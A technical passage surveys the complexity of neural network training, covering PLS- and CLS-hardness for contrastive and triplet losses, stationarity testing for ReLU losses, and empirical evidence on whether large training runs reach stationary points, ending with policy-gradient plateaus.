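Contrastive learning trains a model to map each item, such as an image, to a point in space. The training data are triplets. Each triplet has an anchor item, a positive that should end up close to the anchor, and a negative that should end up further away. For images, the positive is often a cropped or rotated copy of the anchor, and the negative is another image chosen at random.

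Yan and colleagues study several objectives of this kind. The simplest is the total weight of the satisfied triplets, which are those whose anchor is at least as close to the positive as to the negative. A placement is locally optimal if moving any single item would not raise the total. They prove that finding such a placement is PLS-hard, even if all the points lie on a line.

The proof is a reduction from Local Max-Cut. Each vertex of the graph becomes an item, and the proof adds three extra items, X, Y and Z. An edge between u and v becomes a triplet with anchor u, positive X and negative v, with the same weight as the edge. The other triplets act as constraints because their weights are so large that satisfying all the lighter triplets could not make up for violating one of them.

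The triangle's edge weights are 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 7. For each vertex v, two triplets of weight 8 require X to be at least as close to Y as to v, and at least as close to v as to Z. Two triplets of weight 56 keep X, Y and Z in order. Suppose X is at 0, Y at 2 and Z at 3. The vertices a, b and c must then lie between 2 and 3 or between −3 and −2. Two vertices on the same side are at most 1 apart and at least 2 from X, so the triplet for their edge is violated. Two vertices on opposite sides are at least 4 apart and at most 3 from X, so it is satisfied. The total weight of satisfied triplets is therefore 160 plus the value of the cut. If all three vertices start on the right, moving b to the left raises this total from 160 to 166, just as flipping b raises the cut from 0 to 6.

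Similar constructions work in any fixed dimension, where the vertices end up on two opposite rays or segments. They also work for items at the leaves of a tree.

Yan and colleagues also translated graphs with at most four edges per vertex into contrastive problems and ran local search on them. On these graphs, local search takes exponentially many steps from a particular starting cut, and it made the same moves on the contrastive problems as on the original graphs. From random starting points it usually finished quickly, but it is not known whether random starts are enough to avoid long searches in general. The experiment tested only one method, and whether Local Max-Cut is PLS-complete on graphs with at most four edges per vertex is still open.

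### Triplet loss and quadratic functions

Training by gradient descent needs a continuous objective. A common choice is the triplet loss, which the face recognition system FaceNet made popular in 2015. It is the sum over all triplets of

w · max{‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + α, 0}

where a, p and n are the positions of the anchor, positive and negative, w is the triplet's weight, and α is a margin by which the negative should be further away.

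Yan and colleagues prove that finding a first-order stationary point of this loss is CLS-hard when the positions have to stay in a box. They start from the problem of finding a KKT point of a quadratic function on a box, which is CLS-complete. On the interval from 0 to 1 with α = 1, the expression inside the maximum is never negative, so the loss is simply a quadratic function. Two extra items, the pivots, stay fixed at 0 and ½. Apart from constants, a triplet of weight 1 then contributes one of these terms:

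| Anchor | Positive | Negative | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | ½ | x² |
| x | 0 | ½ | x |
| x | 0 | y | 2xy − y² |

Swapping the positive and the negative reverses the sign of the term, so coefficients can be negative even though weights cannot. Solving a small linear system gives the weights for any quadratic function.

For example, an edge of weight 2 with endpoints at x and y contributes 4xy − 2x − 2y to the continuous version of Local Max-Cut. Four triplets of weight 2 reproduce these terms, up to a constant. The triplet (x, 0, y) gives 4xy − 2y², (0, y, ½) cancels the −2y², and (x, ½, 0) and (y, ½, 0) give −2x and −2y. With the constants included, the loss is 8.5 when both endpoints are at 0 and 6.5 when one is at 0 and the other at 1. There is a saddle point at x = y = ½, where the gradient is zero and the loss is 7.5.

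The triplet loss can equal any quadratic function on the box, so the reduction from Local Max-Cut by Kontogiannis and colleagues also applies to it. Finding a second-order stationary point is therefore PLS-hard in this setting.

### What these proofs depend on

As in Local Max-Cut, the hard instances need weights with many digits. If every triplet has weight 1, the discrete search makes no more moves than there are triplets. Repeating a triplet can have the same effect as a larger weight, but matching a weight with fifty binary digits could require up to 2⁵⁰ copies. Trainers sometimes emphasise "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell apart from the anchor, but this doesn't require fifty-digit weights. The previous section's bound on the number of gradient steps applies to the triplet loss whenever the weights and the precision are moderate.

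The box is also unusual, because network weights rarely have hard limits. Without it, items could be more than 1 apart, and the maximum in the loss would cut off some of the terms. The loss would then no longer be quadratic, and the proof would not apply.

Real contrastive training has no pivots either. Yan and colleagues point out that placing every item at 0 gives a stationary point when there are no pivots, and that placing every item on the pivot does so when there is a single pivot. Ordinary triplet loss therefore has a stationary point that is easy to write down, although it is useless because it makes all items look alike. This point is almost always a saddle. Each triplet adds upward curvature in the position of its positive and equal downward curvature in the position of its negative, while its two contributions for the anchor cancel. The curvatures along the coordinates sum to zero,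 so some direction must curve downward unless the loss's quadratic part is zero.

Finally, the proof covers a very simple model, a linear embedding θ·u. The input for item i is a list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, so the item's position is the weight θᵢ. A table of word vectors works the same way. In an image network, all items share the same weights, so training cannot move one item independently of the others. The theorem does not automatically extend to such networks, and a larger network can make the search easier.

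### Testing a given point

For a smooth loss, computing the gradient shows whether a point is stationary, but ReLU losses have kinks where the gradient does not exist. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (Tian and So, 2025) studies how to test stationarity for functions made of finitely many flat pieces. It uses Clarke's definition, under which a point is stationary if some weighted average of the gradients on the adjoining pieces is zero. For example, |w| is stationary at 0 because the slopes on either side, −1 and 1, average to zero.

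Differentiating term by term can give the wrong answer at a kink. The function

max{0, w} − max{0, −w}

is equal to w, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But at w = 0, each of the two terms has a kink with slopes between 0 and 1, so adding the terms' slopes gives every value from 0 to 2. A program that takes the slope of a ReLU at its kink to be 0 would report a gradient of zero, although the point is not stationary.

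No efficient test can avoid such errors in general unless P = NP. Tian and So prove that it is NP-hard to test whether a point is Clarke stationary, even with a tolerance ε of anything below ½. Testing whether it is a local minimum is coNP-hard. The proof for local minima uses functions of the form

min{0, r·maxᵢ|dᵢ| − Σⱼ|d·vⱼ|}

where d is the variable and the vⱼ are given vectors. The value at the origin is 0, so the origin is a local minimum unless the function is negative in some direction. This happens exactly when one can add up the vectors, each with a plus or a minus sign, so that the absolute values of the sum's entries total more than r. With the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the best total is 2, so the origin is a local minimum for r = 2 but not for r = 1. With a hundred vectors there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of signs, and finding the best one is NP-hard.

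The hardness extends to the loss of a shallow convolutional network with ReLUs and max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in a group. For a two-layer ReLU network without pooling, Tian and So show exactly when the term-by-term method works. For each hidden neuron, the examples that put it exactly at its kink fall into two groups, according to whether their terms in the loss bend upward or downward. The method works if no nonzero vector is both a linear combination of the inputs in one group and a linear combination of the inputs in the other. This condition is weaker than the earlier requirement that the data be in general position, which data with yes-or-no features rarely satisfy because at least half of the points lie in a common hyperplane.

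The test may remain hard even when there are few weights. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* gives algorithms that enumerate cases. For one standard way of writing the function, the running time is s^O(d), where s is the length of the input and d is the number of variables. The paper argues that the exponent must grow in proportion to d, assuming that the exponent for finding k vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other must grow in proportion to k. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies this assumption, has been refuted, but that does not refute the assumption. Vassilevska Williams and Zamir refuted a sharper conjecture about the same graph problem in 2026, but the exponent of their algorithm still grows in proportion to k.

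As with local minima, the hardness of testing a given point does not make it hard to find some stationary point. The results also concern weights that lie exactly on a kink. Tian and So note that rounding and randomness make this almost impossible in practice, and away from the kinks the test only requires an ordinary gradient. For points close to a kink, they give an algorithm that detects a nearby stationary point and runs in polynomial time whenever the exact test does.

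Kinks do cause difficulties for gradient descent. Tian and So cite a theorem that, for any number of steps T, any step sizes and any starting point, there is a function of two variables, with slopes of at most 6, on which gradient descent is not at even an approximately stationary point after T steps. The theorem limits only this method, and the function changes with T.

### Global training and the number of digits

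Finding the best weights is a separate problem from local search and from testing a point. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that it is NP-hard for a single ReLU, by a reduction from the problem of covering a set with as few given subsets as possible. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that when weights can be any real numbers, training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is probably harder than anything in NP. However, Brand and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for training ReLU networks of any fixed size in which each hidden neuron feeds into at most one other neuron.

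The 2026 result by Doron-Arad and Mossel limits the number of digits in the weights. Under this limit, deciding whether some weights bring the loss of a deep ReLU network below a threshold is back in NP, because the numbers inside the network stay short enough to compute the loss in polynomial time. A ReLU layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products, which lengthens the numbers by a limited amount. The activation z² roughly doubles their length. The number 3 has two binary digits, but after sixty squarings the result has about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ binary digits. For deep networks with such activations, the same problem is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula.

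A local search problem belongs to PLS only if an algorithm can quickly compute the objective value of any solution. Deep ReLU networks meet this requirement when the weights have a limited number of digits, but deep networks with exact squaring probably do not. Doron-Arad and Mossel's theorem is therefore compatible with ReLU training belonging to PLS, but it is not evidence that training is one of the hard problems in the class. The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a low enough loss exists, which a local search does not have to do.

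### Writing down weights that fit the data

If a network is large enough for its data, a global minimum of the squared loss is easy to construct. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer of n neurons can exactly fit any labels on n distinct inputs, giving zero loss.

The proof first picks a direction a for which the numbers tᵢ = a·uᵢ are all different, and orders the examples so that t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ. It then picks thresholds in between:

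b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ < … < bₙ < tₙ

The network computes t = a·u from its input u, and its output is

c₁·max{0, t − b₁} + … + cₙ·max{0, t − bₙ}

On the first example only the first neuron is active, on the second only the first two, and so on. The equations for the weights c₁, …, cₙ are therefore triangular, and one can solve them one at a time. Suppose three examples have t = 1, 2 and 4 and wanted outputs 5, 3 and 6, and the thresholds are 0, 1.5 and 3. The equations are

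c₁ = 5
2c₁ + 0.5c₂ = 3
4c₁ + 2.5c₂ + c₃ = 6

and the solution is c₁ = 5, c₂ = −14 and c₃ = 21.

The squared loss is then zero, its lowest possible value, so these weights are a global minimum and therefore also a local one. If an input occurs several times with different target outputs, the network should output their mean. The calculation takes about n² steps. Finding a local minimum therefore takes polynomial time for networks with at least as many hidden neurons as distinct inputs, so it cannot be PLS-hard unless PLS is contained in P, or CLS-hard unless CLS is contained in P.

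Other constructions need fewer neurons. According to *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018), two hidden layers can fit N examples with a single output if the product of their widths is at least 4N. Two layers of 2,000 neurons can therefore fit a million examples. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reduces the width to 12 and the depth to about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, but each weight then needs about √N digits. *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) gives an explicit network two neurons wide, with 2N + 4M layers for N examples with M different labels.

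These calculations bypass gradient descent, so they don't measure how fast it is or where it ends up. Zhang and colleagues tested its speed by giving random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a standard collection with ten classes. Stochastic gradient descent still reached 100 per cent training accuracy with a network of about 1.6 million weights, and it took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, it reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy with random labels.

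### Where the fitting argument stops

Trainers often add weight decay, a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the squares of c₁, c₂ and c₃ add up to 662, so λ = 0.01 adds a penalty of at least 6.62 to the exact fit. A network that always outputs the mean of the three targets has a squared loss of 4.67 and needs no weights apart from a bias, so the exact fit is no longer a global minimum. It isn't a stationary point either, because the squared loss has zero slope there while the penalty has a slope of 0.42 in c₃. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the image network AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay, although some other networks still fitted them.

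Language models and classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. With two classes, if the correct label's score leads the other by m, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). A larger lead always lowers the loss, so a network that classifies everything correctly can approach zero loss but never reach it, and there is no global minimum. But the fitting argument still works for ε-stationary points. A lead of 50 reduces the loss to about 2 × 10⁻²², and each further binary digit of precision requires only about 0.7 more lead.

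Large language models are trained on far more data than they can memorise. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights can store at most 1.6 trillion bits, so it cannot memorise ten trillion tokens if each contains even one bit of unpredictable information. Its lowest possible loss is therefore above zero, and nobody can find the best weights by solving a triangular system.

Reinforcement learning has no target outputs to fit. The trainer observes the reward only for answers the model produces. If someone already knew the best answer to every prompt, the task would become ordinary supervised learning.

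### Local minima that ignore the inputs

Even where exact fitting fails, a local minimum can be easy to find, for a reason similar to the one that forced Yan and colleagues to add pivots. For example, a feedforward ReLU network with at least one hidden layer has a local minimum where all weights are zero, all hidden biases are −1, and the output biases give the best constant prediction. Every hidden neuron outputs zero at this point, and still does after any sufficiently small change to the weights and biases. The network's output near this point therefore depends only on the output biases, which are already optimal.

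For the squared loss, the best constant output is the mean of the targets, which gives the loss of 4.67 in the example. For cross-entropy, it predicts each label with its frequency in the data. The construction works for any number of examples and any network size. It also works with weight decay if the penalty leaves out the biases, because the weights are already zero. Finding some local minimum of such a loss is therefore not PLS-hard unless PLS is contained in P.

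Smooth activations cannot switch a neuron off completely, but setting all weights to zero and the output biases to their optimal values still gives a stationary point. Changing an earlier weight has no effect on the output because the last layer's weights are zero. Changing a last-layer weight shifts the output equally for every example, which has no first-order effect on the loss because the output biases are optimal. With small changes, the construction also works for language model architectures. The stationary point is usually a saddle point.

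These solutions are worthless as models, but they rule out the simplest version of the claim that training inherits the hardness of PLS, the version in which any stationary point or local minimum counts as a solution. A more relevant theorem would be about finding a local optimum with a lower loss than some partly trained starting point. This problem can still be a local search problem, but nobody appears to have shown that it is hard for standard networks.

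### Wide networks and bad local minima

The network with silent neurons is also at a bad local minimum, so we cannot assume that every local minimum is good. Theorists have instead looked for conditions under which gradient descent avoids the bad ones. Most of their results predate 2025 and concern very wide networks.

They use a table H with a row and a column for each of the n examples, the empirical tangent kernel. Each entry is the inner product of two gradients, those of the network's output on the two examples. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, derives a simple inequality for the squared loss S, averaged over the examples:

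‖∇S‖² ≥ (4/n)·λₘᵢₙ(H)·S

where λₘᵢₙ(H) is the smallest eigenvalue of H. Wherever this eigenvalue is positive, the gradient can be zero only if the loss is zero, so there are no bad local minima or saddle points. In the network with silent neurons, only the output bias affects the output. All the entries of H are then 1, and its smallest eigenvalue is zero as soon as there are two examples. In a very wide network with random starting weights, H usually starts with a positive smallest eigenvalue and changes so little during training that the eigenvalue stays positive.

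The inequality also makes gradient descent fast. As the previous section showed, a step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇S‖²/(2L). If ‖∇S‖² is at least αS for some constant α, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − α/(2L). For α = 1 and L = 100, about 6,900 steps reduce the loss by a factor of 10¹⁵. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of digits of precision, so gradient descent can reach even the exponentially high precision that the hardness theorems require.

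In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) used a related kernel to explain why networks learn random labels more slowly than true ones. The guarantees in this line of work typically require the network's width to grow at least in proportion to the number of examples, and often as a higher power of it. For some simplified shallow networks, theorists have also proved that training from a random start has a high probability of avoiding all local minima that are much worse than the best one.

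Chatterjee's own theorem keeps the width fixed but requires the inputs to be linearly independent. It also assumes that training starts with zero weights in the first layer, positive weights between the hidden layers and large weights in the output layer. With smooth, increasing activations and a small enough step size, gradient descent then converges to zero loss. But inputs can be linearly independent only if each contains at least as many numbers as there are examples. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the theorem could cover at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training images. Chatterjee states that the theorem gives no guarantee for typical deep learning, where the examples far outnumber the input dimensions. Large language models fall outside all of these theorems, and how close their training comes to a stationary point has to be measured.

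## What points real training runs reach

In theorems about gradient descent, the search usually ends once the norm of the gradient falls below some ε. People who train large networks stop for other reasons, so a finished model may not be near a stationary point.

### How a training run stops

A large run normally has a fixed budget of tokens or computing time, and a schedule that lowers the learning rate (the step size η) as the budget runs out. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) documents one such run in unusual detail, for a language model with 1.6 billion weights and a budget of 400 billion tokens. The learning rate rose for the first 667 steps, then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. Training ended after 80,957 steps because the tokens had run out. The recipe checks the length of the gradient only to guard against large values. It shortens any gradient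 longer than 1, and it skips five steps if the length exceeds 5, which happened twice.

The loss on held-out text was still falling slowly at the end of training. It was 2.63 after 200 billion tokens, 2.59 after 350 billion and 2.58 after 400 billion. Donaghy and colleagues fitted a power law to the curve but could not tell from the data at what level, if any, it would flatten out.

A training run may not even complete its planned schedule. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that the schedule for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, would have reached a tenth of the peak learning rate at 5 trillion tokens, but its developers stopped it at 4 trillion. They then trained the model on 50 billion tokens of a different mix of text while lowering the learning rate to zero. Changing the mix changes the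 loss function, so a local minimum of the first loss need not be a local minimum of the second. The weights also stop changing when the learning rate reaches zero, whether or not they are at a local minimum.

### Loss that settles while the gradient does not

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the gradient directly in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*. They trained ResNet101, an image network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and divided the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs. Within each stage the loss levelled off, but the length of the gradient stayed roughly the same.

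They then tested several possible explanations. To check whether the steps were too large, they tried constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The gradient never approached zero at any of these rates, and it was larger at the smaller ones. It also did not shrink in a longer run of 300 epochs at 0.01, where the loss made no clear progress after about epoch 50. To check whether the kinks in ReLUs were the cause, they trained Transformer-XL, a language model they describe as differentiable, on the WikiText-103 data set, and saw the same behaviour.

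The last suspect was sampling error. A gradient g computed on B random examples is the full gradient plus noise, and its expected squared length is

‖∇f‖² + σ²/B

where σ² is the variance of the gradient for a single example. Small samples therefore make the gradient look too long. In a check on ImageNet, the estimated length fell from 2.68 on a small sample to 0.70 on about 164,000 images. The last three estimates were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70, so most of the original 2.68 was noise, but the remaining 0.70 was not.

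CIFAR10 was an exception in that the gradient did go to zero. The network could fit all the training images, and when the weights are bounded, a cross-entropy loss near zero means the gradient is near zero too.

A one-dimensional example shows how a loss can level off away from any minimum. The function √(1 + w²) has its minimum at w = 0, where its value is 1. With η = 4, a step from w = √3 leads to −√3, and the next step leads back. The loss is 2 and the slope has magnitude about 0.87 at every step. Starting at w = 1 soon leads to the same cycle. With η = 3, the search settles into a smaller cycle with a loss of 1.5, and for any η below 2 it converges to the minimum.

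Zhang and colleagues prove something similar for smooth networks. If the average loss has stopped changing but the gradient has not vanished, a step with a small enough learning rate lowers the average loss. This helps explain why the loss often drops when trainers cut the learning rate. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, had already presented evidence that weights can move far through flat regions while the loss appears to have converged.

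### The edge of stability

The cycle in the example appears because the function curves too sharply for the step size. On the quadratic ½ax², a gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηa. If a = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so x changes sign at each step but shrinks toward zero. At η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and the magnitude of x grows without limit. The boundary between shrinking and growing is at a = 2/η. With many variables, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, known as the sharpness, determines whether descent is stable.

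The proof that bounds the number of gradient steps has the same threshold, because it guarantees that a step lowers the loss only when the smoothness constant L is below 2/η.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that sharpness reaches this threshold even in successful training. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR10 images and used all of them at every step, so there was no sampling noise. With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose steadily until it reached the threshold of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as the quadratic model predicts. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump.

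At this point the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 200, whereas training on a true quadratic would have diverged. The loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer spans. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. In another run they cut η from 2/200 to 2/300, and the sharpness immediately began to climb towards the new threshold of 300.

The curvature along the path therefore depends on the step size, so L in the step bound is not a constant of the problem. Very small steps do avoid the edge, but training then takes many more of them. When Cohen and colleagues followed the path of infinitesimally small steps for VGG, another image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the threshold throughout would require η to be less than about 0.0009. On a small network, training took 3,700 steps with a stable step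 size and 1,000 with a larger, unstable one.

Training at the edge of stability can still converge. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple function on which the loss oscillates before training converges to a point with sharpness just below 2/η. So training at the edge of stability doesn't by itself show that a run failed to reach a minimum.

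### The path behind the oscillations

The function f(x, s) = ½sx², where s is the curvature along x, shows why training at the edge does not diverge. Its slope in s is ½x², which is positive whenever x is not zero. Descent therefore lowers the curvature as x swings from side to side, and wider swings lower it faster. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. If descent starts at x = 1 and s = 21, the swings grow to about 1.8 over ten steps while s falls to 19.9. The swings then shrink because s is below the threshold.

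In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) build a theory on this effect. They average out the oscillations and derive a differential equation, the central flow, for the smooth path that remains. The measured loss is the loss along this path plus an amount due to the oscillations. The loss along the path falls steadily, even when the measured loss goes up. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, but the flow accurately predicts long stretches of training on several practical architectures.

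At the edge of stability, gradient descent behaves roughly as if it were minimising the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The 2021 paper makes the same comparison. Descent can stall where reducing the loss further would require moving to a sharper region. Such a point resembles a KKT point of the constrained problem more than a local minimum of the loss. Lowering the learning rate relaxes the constraint by raising 2/η.

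### Gradient norms late in training

Developers of language models routinely log the length of the minibatch gradient. In the OPEN-1B run, the median length was 0.13, and most of training used batches of about 4.7 million tokens. This number includes an unknown amount of noise, so we can't determine the length of the full gradient from it.

Minibatch gradients can be nonzero even at an exact minimum. Suppose a model has one weight w, which is also its output, and is trained on two examples with target outputs 1 and −1. Under the squared loss, the minimum is at w = 0, where the slopes for the two examples are −2 and 2. These cancel in the full gradient, but a batch of one example still has a gradient of size 2. Text is similar, because the same opening words can have many continuations. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) points out that minibatch gradients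 shrink to nearly zero on small data sets such as CIFAR10, but that we shouldn't expect this when a model sees noisy data only once.

The gradient norm can even rise during long runs. When Defazio trained a language model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens, the norm more than doubled towards the end. This happens because of normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant c leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the gradient with respect to those weights by c. The gradient can therefore become much smaller without the model improving.

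Weight decay works in the opposite direction. At each step it shrinks the squared length of the weights x by a fraction of about 2λη, where λ is the strength of the decay. The gradient g is at right angles to these weights, so a step along it adds η²‖g‖². The two effects balance when

‖g‖/‖x‖ = √(2λ/η)

With weight decay λ = 0.05, the formula gives a gradient-to-weight ratio of 3.2 at a learning rate of η = 0.01 and 32 at η = 0.0001. The weights therefore shrink relative to their gradient as the schedule lowers η, although the actual ratio lags behind the formula because smaller steps also slow the adjustment. The formula is for plain stochastic gradient descent, but Defazio derives a similar one for AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. When he lowered the weight decay along with the learning rate, the rise largely disappeared and the loss was lower.

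Other runs show the same pattern. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a model with 1.2 billion weights whose attention-layer gradients grew late in training as the weights in those layers shrank. In a separate comparison, the run with weight decay reached a lower final validation loss than the run without it. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a strong weight decay of 0.5 raised gradient norms sharply towards the end of training, though the effect of weight decay varied between optimisers. A larger gradient is therefore compatible with a better model.

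Some of these losses have no stationary point. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves this for a class of networks with normalisation and a weight decay penalty. For the weights before a normalisation layer, the gradient of the data term is perpendicular to the weights, while the gradient of the penalty points along them. The two can cancel only if the weights are zero, but then the normalisation would divide by zero. In practice, networks add a tiny constant to the divisor. This can create stationary points, but the loss curves too sharply there for gradient descent with a normal step size to settle.

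The adaptive optimiser Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. As Donaghy and colleagues explain, the size of an update then depends mainly on the learning rate and hardly on the scale of the gradient. The learning rate schedule alone can therefore explain why the weights slow down at the end of a run. Kinks matter less for recent language models than for ReLU networks, since many of these models, including OPEN-1B, use smooth activations.

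### Curvature around the weights of language models

Negative curvature is a more reliable sign that a point is not a local minimum. At a local minimum of a smooth loss, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Rescaling the weights by fixed factors changes the size of the eigenvalues, but not whether any are negative.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found negative curvature throughout the training of language models with up to 787 million weights. Where curvature is negative, a quadratic approximation of the loss predicts divergence at any learning rate η, because each step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature −c by 1 + ηc. Actual training stays stable because the approximation holds only near the current weights. The most negative eigenvalue was usually less than a tenth the size of the largest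 positive one. These weight settings were not local minima, though some might still pass the approximate second-order test, which tolerates slight negative curvature.

Two other measurements agree. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) examines a trained language model with only 6.6 million weights. Its gradient was short, numerically about a thousandth of the largest curvature, but the Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so the weights were probably close to a saddle point, or at least in a region shaped like one. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. The paper acknowledges that this result is only indicative. OpenAI has not published the training data, so the test used short passages from another data set, and a local minimum of the training loss can have negative curvature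 on the loss for other data.

A convex model describes late training well. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million weights and saved it after every tenth of the run. From each saved point, they continued training on a convex quadratic approximation instead of the real loss. From the first two saved points, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10 per cent for at most 0.3 per cent of the run. From the point nine tenths of the way through, it did so for 8.4 to 10 per cent of the run, depending on batch size.

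Their approximation excludes negative curvature. Its success suggests that the negative directions Cai and colleagues found have little effect on the loss over the last tenth of a run. Late training would then resemble a noisy descent into a convex bowl, even though the true landscape also has gentle slopes leading out of it.

The two groups disagree about how often language models train at the edge of stability. Cai and colleagues offset the negative curvature and then raised the learning rate in the quadratic model. A slight increase, such as 20 per cent, made this model diverge at most points. This sensitivity disappeared when the learning rate had decayed far enough or the batches were small. Meterez and colleagues varied the batch size as well as the learning rate, and concluded that training with small batches is also at an edge, one that depends on noise. The two studies agree about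 large batches. If Cai and colleagues are right about the decay phase, oscillation no longer keeps the weights from settling at the end of training, but the negative curvature remains.

The largest model measured throughout training is OLMo-2 7B. At each checkpoint, Kalra and colleagues searched along the update direction for the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. The critical sharpness is two divided by this rate, and estimating it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. It dropped early in training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and the second stage as the learning rate fell, so the local landscape was still changing late in the run. But critical sharpness only measures the update direction, so it can't detect negative curvature in other directions.

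Plots of the loss are even less conclusive. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) plotted the loss along a random line through the current weights of models with 93 and 170 million weights. The plots show basins, which are wider after training with small batches and deeper after training with large ones. But the curvature along a random line is close to the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If 99 per cent of them were 1 and the rest −1, the curvature would be about 0.98, and a saddle point would look like the bottom of a bowl. The paper's theory assumes that late training stays near a global minimum, which such plots can't confirm.

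### What the success of training is evidence for

None of these measurements shows a large language model at a local minimum, and the negative eigenvalues are direct evidence that the models Cai and colleagues trained were not at one. Training produces useful models without solving the local-optimum problem, so its success is not evidence that the problem is easy. In 1988 Johnson and colleagues had better reason to be optimistic about local search, because the searches they knew of reached local optima. In deep learning, training does this mainly when a network can fit all its data, as on CIFAR10, and in those cases one can write down a global minimum directly.

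The hardness of finding a local optimum is also no evidence that training will fail to lower the loss. The held-out loss of OPEN-1B fell from 6.59 to 2.58, which required only a long series of steps that were useful on average. A PLS-hardness theorem for its training loss would be compatible with that fall.

A training run's failure to reach a local optimum also doesn't show that finding one is hard. The minimum of √(1 + w²) is obviously at w = 0, yet gradient descent with step size η = 4 never reaches it from w = 1. In large runs, limited budgets, noisy gradients or large steps can each keep the weights away from an optimum that a slower search using more compute might find.

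## Optimising a reward with policy gradients

The gradient of the expected reward weights each action by how often the model already takes it, so an action the model almost never takes has almost no influence on training, however good it is. This can stall a reinforcement learning run, whereas training on labelled examples mostly avoids the problem.

### A choice among actions

The simplest case is a single choice among n actions. Action a has a fixed reward rₐ and a weight θₐ, and the model picks it with probability

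πₐ = exp(θₐ) / (exp(θ₁) + … + exp(θₙ))

Language models use the same formula, the softmax, to choose their next token. The expected reward is

J(θ) = π₁r₁ + … + πₙrₙ

Suppose we raise θₐ by a tiny amount δ. Then πₐ grows by a fraction δ, and all the probabilities, including πₐ, shrink by a fraction δπₐ so that they still add up to 1. The expected reward changes by δπₐrₐ − δπₐJ, and so

∂J/∂θₐ = πₐ(rₐ − J)

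The difference rₐ − J is the action's advantage, which measures how much better it is than the model's current average.

Suppose there are two actions with rewards 1 and 0.9, and the model takes the better one with probability p = 10⁻⁶. Then J is about 0.9, and the two components of the gradient are about 10⁻⁷ and −10⁻⁷. The start already passes as an ε-stationary point for ε = 10⁻⁶, although the model takes the worse action almost every time. If the weights follow the gradient continuously, p changes at the rate

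dp/dt = 0.2p²(1 − p)²

While p is small, this is about 0.2p², so the time to reach p = ½ is about 5 divided by the starting probability, or 5 × 10⁶ units. With a step size of 0.4, that is 12.5 million steps. The two weights differ by only 13.8 at the start, but this time grows exponentially with the difference.

This is a plateau, unrelated to PLS-hardness, since anyone who tries each action once can see which reward is larger. Other ways of updating the weights are also much faster. Supervised training on the better action minimises −ln p, whose slope in θ₁ has magnitude almost 1 at the same starting point, and p reaches ½ in about seven time units. The natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to undo the effect of small probabilities, adds each action's advantage to its weight. The difference between the weights then changes at a constant rate of 0.1, so p reaches ½ after about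 138 time units.

The reward also has no local optimum at any finite weights, because J keeps rising as θ₁ − θ₂ grows. Similarly, the falling S-shaped curve from the first section has no minimum.

### Convergence in the limit and exponential delays

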